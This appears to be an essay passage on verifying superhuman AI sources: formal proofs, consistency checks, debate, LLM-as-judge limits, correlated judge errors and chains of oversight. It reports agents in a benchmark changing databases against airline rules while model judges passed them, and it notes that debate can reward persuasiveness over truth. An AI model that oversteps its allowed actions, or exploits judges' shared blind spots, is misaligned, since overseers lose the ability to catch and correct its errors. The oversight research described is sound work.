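| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Manuscripts checked in Lean | 162 |
| Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day or so | 3 |
| Manuscripts that OpenAI revised in the same period | 14 |

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the 42 per cent figure, and *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) gives the count of 162 manuscripts. The two figures are probably compatible, because many results have several manuscripts and the Lean proof may cover only the main one. OpenAI claimed to have completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which tend to be the easiest to check.

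A wrong sign led to the three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, on which the other two depended. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Reports differ on who found the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

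More results could fail in the same way. OpenAI's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem (whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other new results from the release. Leech and his colleagues described both as unconfirmed. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86 per cent.

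The easiest result to trust is also one of the most remarkable. The claim is that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and the Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of all the important ones at exactly 1/2. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's public library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a misleading statement, and they link to a replication of the check. But on 10 October they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

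Progress on the manuscripts without Lean proofs has been slower. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Few of the new manuscripts will get that much attention. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. An experienced mathematician found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The same article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker OpenAI model, called at least one of the best-known results a serious hallucination when asked about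 the release, but a weaker model's verdict is weak evidence against the result.

thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more by now. This is a reasonable argument about the famous problems, but it is less convincing about manuscripts that nobody can follow or has much reason to read. Liu reports that a checking tool from his own team found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, which the company's model had overlooked. Mistakes in a long proof range from misprints to fatal gaps, and 11 preprints may not be typical, so this does not mean that most of the theorems are false. It does suggest that the early list of 17 withdrawals and revisions was far from complete.

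At the end of November, Infobae quoted Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that most of the results would turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

Checking a theorem is also different from learning from it, because a mathematician can be sure from a Lean proof that a theorem is true without having any idea why. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups of results for new methods that mathematicians could use elsewhere, and did not try to certify the proofs.

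### Catching a source in a contradiction

Most claims have no formal proof, but a judge can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that only one can win. The true probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so together the forecasts are at least 20 percentage points too high. A judge who knows nothing about politics can work this out, although she cannot tell whether one forecast is wrong by 20 points or both are wrong by 10.

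She could also make money from it. If the forecaster is willing to bet at his own odds, she can sell him a 60p ticket on each of the two candidates, which pays £1 if that candidate wins. She collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues tried this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine far stronger than any human could give opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. A mirror image of a position, for example, has the same value as the original if neither side can castle. If the engine rates White as winning in one and losing in the other, a beginner can tell that at least one evaluation is wrong. In another test, a model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his record. GPT-4 also made forecasts in which a sporting record improved and then worsened,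 which is impossible.

Those models are now old, but the method does not depend on the model being tested. Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed it for forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), where they measured each inconsistency by how much a bettor could gain from it. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This is useful because a judge can measure consistency immediately but cannot score a forecast about 2050 until then.

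A consistent source can still be wrong, like a machine that rates wines by the weight of the bottle. If developers trained a model to avoid contradictions, it might also learn to repeat its first mistake. The judge should therefore put related questions to separate copies of the model that cannot see one another's answers. This prevents the copies from adjusting their answers to match, but they may still share an error.

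### When nobody agrees what a good experiment would find

An experiment in physics or biology has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. To check a claim about nature, a judge has to build an apparatus or trust someone else's, and she needs some way to tell whether it works.

A result is often easy to check, even for someone who could not have produced it. In the 1970s, Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. Building one took a great deal of tacit knowledge, and no laboratory succeeded using published papers alone. But everyone could agree on whether a laser worked, because a working one could burn things.

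Joseph Weber said his detectors were picking up gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors that picked up nothing. Physicists couldn't decide whose detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves to pick up, and they couldn't find that out without a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Someone who believed in the waves could judge Weber's experiment competent because it found them, and a sceptic could judge it incompetent for the same reason.

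Weber's critics tried to resolve this by testing the detectors with an artificial signal of known strength. They found that their way of analysing the data picked up such pulses better than his. Weber replied that his was better for real gravitational waves, which might have a different shape. The test was therefore useful only to people who already agreed roughly on what the waves were like.

The historian of physics Allan Franklin objects that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claims and were not reasoning in a circle. Weber once reported that his detector and another laboratory's had registered signals at the same moments, but the two records used clocks that were four hours apart, so the signals had not occurred together. Physicists could see that this result was wrong without deciding whether gravitational waves existed. Collins would reply that no single mistake forced anyone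 to give up the whole claim, and Weber did not give it up. The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound, since an error like this can discredit one experiment and still leave open whether a better one would find the effect.

Physicists have since escaped the regress for gravitational waves. In August 2017, LIGO and its European counterpart, Virgo, detected waves from two colliding neutron stars, and a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky about two seconds later. Telescopes then found the glow of the collision. Astronomers already trusted the satellite and telescopes for other reasons, so they did not have to assume that the wave detectors worked.

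A superhuman source could put scientists back in the position of Weber's colleagues by predicting a faint effect and designing the only instrument sensitive enough to find it. If they built the instrument and found nothing, the source could say they had built it badly. They would have no good way to tell whether this was true unless the source also predicted something they could look for with instruments they already trusted.

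## Setting one superior source to judge another

Scientists who cannot tell whether a superior source has designed a sound instrument could ask a second superior source. They could hold a debate, in which the second source attacks the design, the first defends it, and the scientists, though weaker than both, decide who is right. The debaters can reduce what the scientists have to check. The scientists could instead delegate the judging, so that the second source marks the design and they accept the mark. This restores downward discrimination if the second source really is better than the first, but the scientists then need some reason to trust the second source.

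### How an objection can narrow a question

Suppose one program reports a total for a million receipts, and a second program reports that the total is wrong. An auditor who has no time to add up the receipts herself asks the first program for separate totals for the two halves of the pile, and checks that these add up to the original figure. The second program marks one half's total as wrong, the first program splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds the dispute is down to a single receipt, which the auditor checks herself.

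If the original total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals is wrong at every step, so the second program can trace the error to a receipt. If all the totals are right, its challenge ends at a receipt that matches the first program's figure. Unlike the judge in an interactive proof, the auditor needs no random numbers, but she needs an opponent that can find the error and has a reason to expose it.

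In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so telling the truth would be the best way to win. In their experiments, debaters revealed parts of an image to a judge with a limited view, which helped the judge classify it.

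Later results were mixed, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long passages that the judges could not read. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, partly because the debaters showed them relevant parts of the passage. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the passage too. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information but was weaker than the debaters. On these problems they found smaller gains or none. Someone judging a superhuman source would often be in this second position, able to see the whole proof or design but unable to tell whether it was right.

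### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and an argument for it. A second copy, the critic, wrote a response agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed answers with only the proposer's argument. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A computer could check all the answers, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

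They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge that passes everything scores badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
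| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges passed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, it often rejected correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself, much as Socrates would have predicted. Also showing it the critic's opening verdict raised the share of correct answers it accepted by 33 percentage points.

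In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but that did not help a judge who could already check as well as the critic. These judges also checked less themselves once they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic. With one, it did so only 16 to 31 per cent of the time and mostly summarised what the critic had said. With only five pairs, we cannot tell how much the critics' lack of advantage and the judges' reduced checking each mattered.

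The three successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, so debate seems to have given them most of their critics' ability and little beyond it. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as strong as the debaters, judge scores rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with a single adviser but hardly changed with a critic (0.83 to 0.84). The benefit of debate therefore fell from 14 points to about 3.

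Some of the 14 points also came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer and work through an example. With simpler instructions, the weaker judge did better with a single adviser, and the benefit of debate fell to 7.3 points. Under the original instructions, the judge sometimes invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overruled both debaters when they had agreed. A weak judge who insists on her own check can lose accuracy if she does it badly.

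The critic's first statement produced the whole improvement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Adding a second independent adviser also made no measurable difference for the pair of programming models that debate had helped, and it made the judge worse for the weaker pair. So the judge benefited from a specific objection it could check, such as an input on which a program would fail. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with answers that a computer can check, so it is unclear how often a critic could offer such an objection to a legal argument or the design of an experiment.

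### Good debaters and right answers

An observer who cannot check an objection can still notice whether anyone answers it. She can infer from the way one expert argued that this expert probably knows more, and is therefore probably right. Goldman calls this indirect justification. Her belief rests on these two inferences, either of which can fail, rather than on having followed the argument itself. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people can sell a convincing manner for a high price, as the sophists did in ancient Greece and expert witnesses do in court. Training an AI system to win debates creates the same incentive to seem convincing.

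Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, used debates to rank models, and their results show why it matters what a judge wants to find out. For each of 50 exam questions, they gave one model the official answer to defend, and another model proposed and defended a different one. The judge, GPT-4o, did not know which answer was official. Eleven models debated one another in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates.

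This was a good way to compare the debaters. The ranking by debates won was close to the ranking by ordinary exam scores, and only one of the 55 pairings did not fit the order. Debate also revealed cramming. When Cao and Zhao trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the exam questions, its exam score rose from 50 to 82 per cent, but it got worse at debating.

Debate could fail badly as a way to find the right answer. When Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest, it won only 10 per cent of the time. Some of the official answers may have been wrong and some of DeepSeek V3's alternatives acceptable, but this is unlikely to have been true in nine cases out of ten. The judge recognised the better debater and so usually chose the wrong answer. This result clearly illustrates the objection that debate rewards persuasiveness rather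 than truth, although the debaters were very unequal. Two copies of the same model would at least be equally persuasive.

Even an equal opponent may be unable to expose a mistake. In the receipts example, the second program can do the sums, so it can always identify the wrong half. But a source might give an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false. The opponent might be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the false step, which leaves it with nothing specific to show the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that aims to reduce it, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that form.

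### When one model marks another

Developers more often skip the debate and have one model mark another's work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) suggested this because human ratings are slow and expensive. The judge model either picks the better of two answers or marks a single answer. Strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but they tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, finds that developers now use such verdicts to compare models, reward them during training, and filter their artificial training data. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most of these systems treat the verdicts as true or correct them only roughly.

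A judge much better than the model it grades is in the same position as the examiner with the flawed proof. But a developer most needs help judging its newest model, which may be better than any available judge. The usual remedy is to have people check some of the judge's verdicts and correct for its mistakes.

Suppose a judge marks 100,000 of a new model's answers and passes 86 per cent. Experts mark another 1,000 answers and pass 90 per cent, while the judge passes only 87 per cent of those. The judge was 3 points too harsh where the experts could check it, so the developer adds 3 points and estimates that the new model is right 89 per cent of the time. As a formula,

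$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

where s is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, s̃ is the judge's verdict in the same form, N is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and n is the number that the experts mark too.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labour such methods can save. If the judge's verdicts cost nothing and the developer combines them with the experts' labels in the best possible way, each expert label is worth

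$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Their main theorem says that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, this factor cannot exceed 2, however many verdicts the judge gives. It applies to every method that gets the right answer on average and to verdicts of "right" or "wrong". A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

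Suppose the new model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times. At best, the judge catches all 10 of the model's wrong answers, and its own 10 mistakes are right answers that it marks wrong. It then rejects 20 answers, half of them correct, which makes ρ² about 0.44 and the factor 1.8. With this judge, a thousand expert labels would give the same precision as 1,800 without it. Any other judge with 10 mistakes would save fewer labels. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that judges cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

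The developer cannot safely leave out the experts' labels, because even an accurate judge can put good models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might answer 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while two better models get all of those right and some of the others too, scoring 80 and 90 per cent. The first model agrees with the judge on the 70 per cent that both get right and the 20 per cent that both get wrong, or 90 per cent in all. The second agrees on only 80 per cent, so the judge ranks it lower. When errors were independent, as in the earlier case, agreement rose with a source's accuracy, but here it falls because each extra question a model gets right is one the judge gets wrong.

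Real classifiers are less extreme, but Dorner and colleagues report that they often come close to this pattern. They had Llama 3 70B, which answered 79 per cent of a standard exam correctly, mark the ten best models of July 2024. Its ranking was badly wrong, though not fully reversed. They also proved that a judge whose verdicts match the truth 85 per cent of the time for every model could still reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart. Since the best models usually differ by a few points, a judge's verdicts would have to match the truth more than 99 per cent of the time to guarantee the right order.

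For a superhuman source there may be no expert labels to start from, so a method that doubles their value would not help.

### A consistent judge that missed forbidden actions

Judges can also miss mistakes that take no special knowledge to recognise. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's rules did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and a language model that read the transcript passed it.

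Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. The model judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, even when Im gave it the rules or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the rules, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly.

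A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database and whether it should have. The program got the second answer from the benchmark's answer key, which a company with real customers wouldn't have, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. But the program also checked the database directly, while the judge relied on a conversation in which everything seemed fine.

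When the judge marked a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2 per cent of the time.

### Judges that make the source's mistakes

A judge will not notice an error that it would have made itself, so it matters whether different models make the same errors. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two good models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent by chance. An older measure, error consistency, allows for this:

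$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen by chance. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 94 per cent of questions, k is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that they always fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, passed 71 per cent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B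 and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, each only with models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A developer therefore cannot rely on a rival's model to be an independent judge. The finding is a correlation in models that are now old, and the study does not establish why the errors converge.

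Judges also favour their own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long texts and then choose between their own answer and another model's. They kept only the cases where one answer was right and the other wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer 73 per cent of the time, but that answer was right only 66 per cent of the time. As a judge, it was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong. Weaker models, however, tended to underrate themselves.

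The bias arose partly because the judges recognised their own style. When two words of a judge's answer were replaced with synonyms, the judge was less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its rival's answer so that both were in the same style. The bias grew, though they had expected it to shrink further. With no difference in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Hiding who wrote each answer cannot remove that kind of preference, because a judge that believes a wrong answer has, from its own point of view, a good reason to prefer it. The same concern applies to the test in which GPT-6 Astra marked research papers that included its own.

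### Who judges the judge?

If people rely on a judge they cannot check, they can ask another judge to check it, and so on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a short chain of this kind. The researchers used 54 directories of code to test a model that judged code quality. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and another model, calibrated on those scores, labeled the other 39. So for most of the directories, a good result meant that one model agreed with another.

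Suppose that a longer chain has five links and that each link is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

With ten links, it is about 60 per cent. If a link fails, the last verdict may still be right, but only by luck.

If the links tend to make the same errors, all five are right together more often, and in the extreme case 95 per cent of the time. But their agreement then shows much less. Suppose that all five judges answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and all five agree:

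| How the judges' errors are related | How often all five agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77% | 1 time in 2.5 million |
| 2% of questions mislead all five, other errors independent | 86% | 1 time in 43 |
| All errors shared | 100% | 1 time in 20 |

A small overlap therefore removes most of the value of agreement. To someone who saw only the verdicts, the second group would look more reliable because its members agree more often. Adding judges with the same blind spot would not help, since the same 2 per cent of questions would mislead them all.

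By Goldman's test, a second expert's opinion counts if he reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. It also counts if he heard the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found that none held.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied chains in which each AI system oversees a stronger one, using four kinds of contest, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in strength, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In all four contests, oversight became less likely to succeed as the strongest system in the chain grew stronger.
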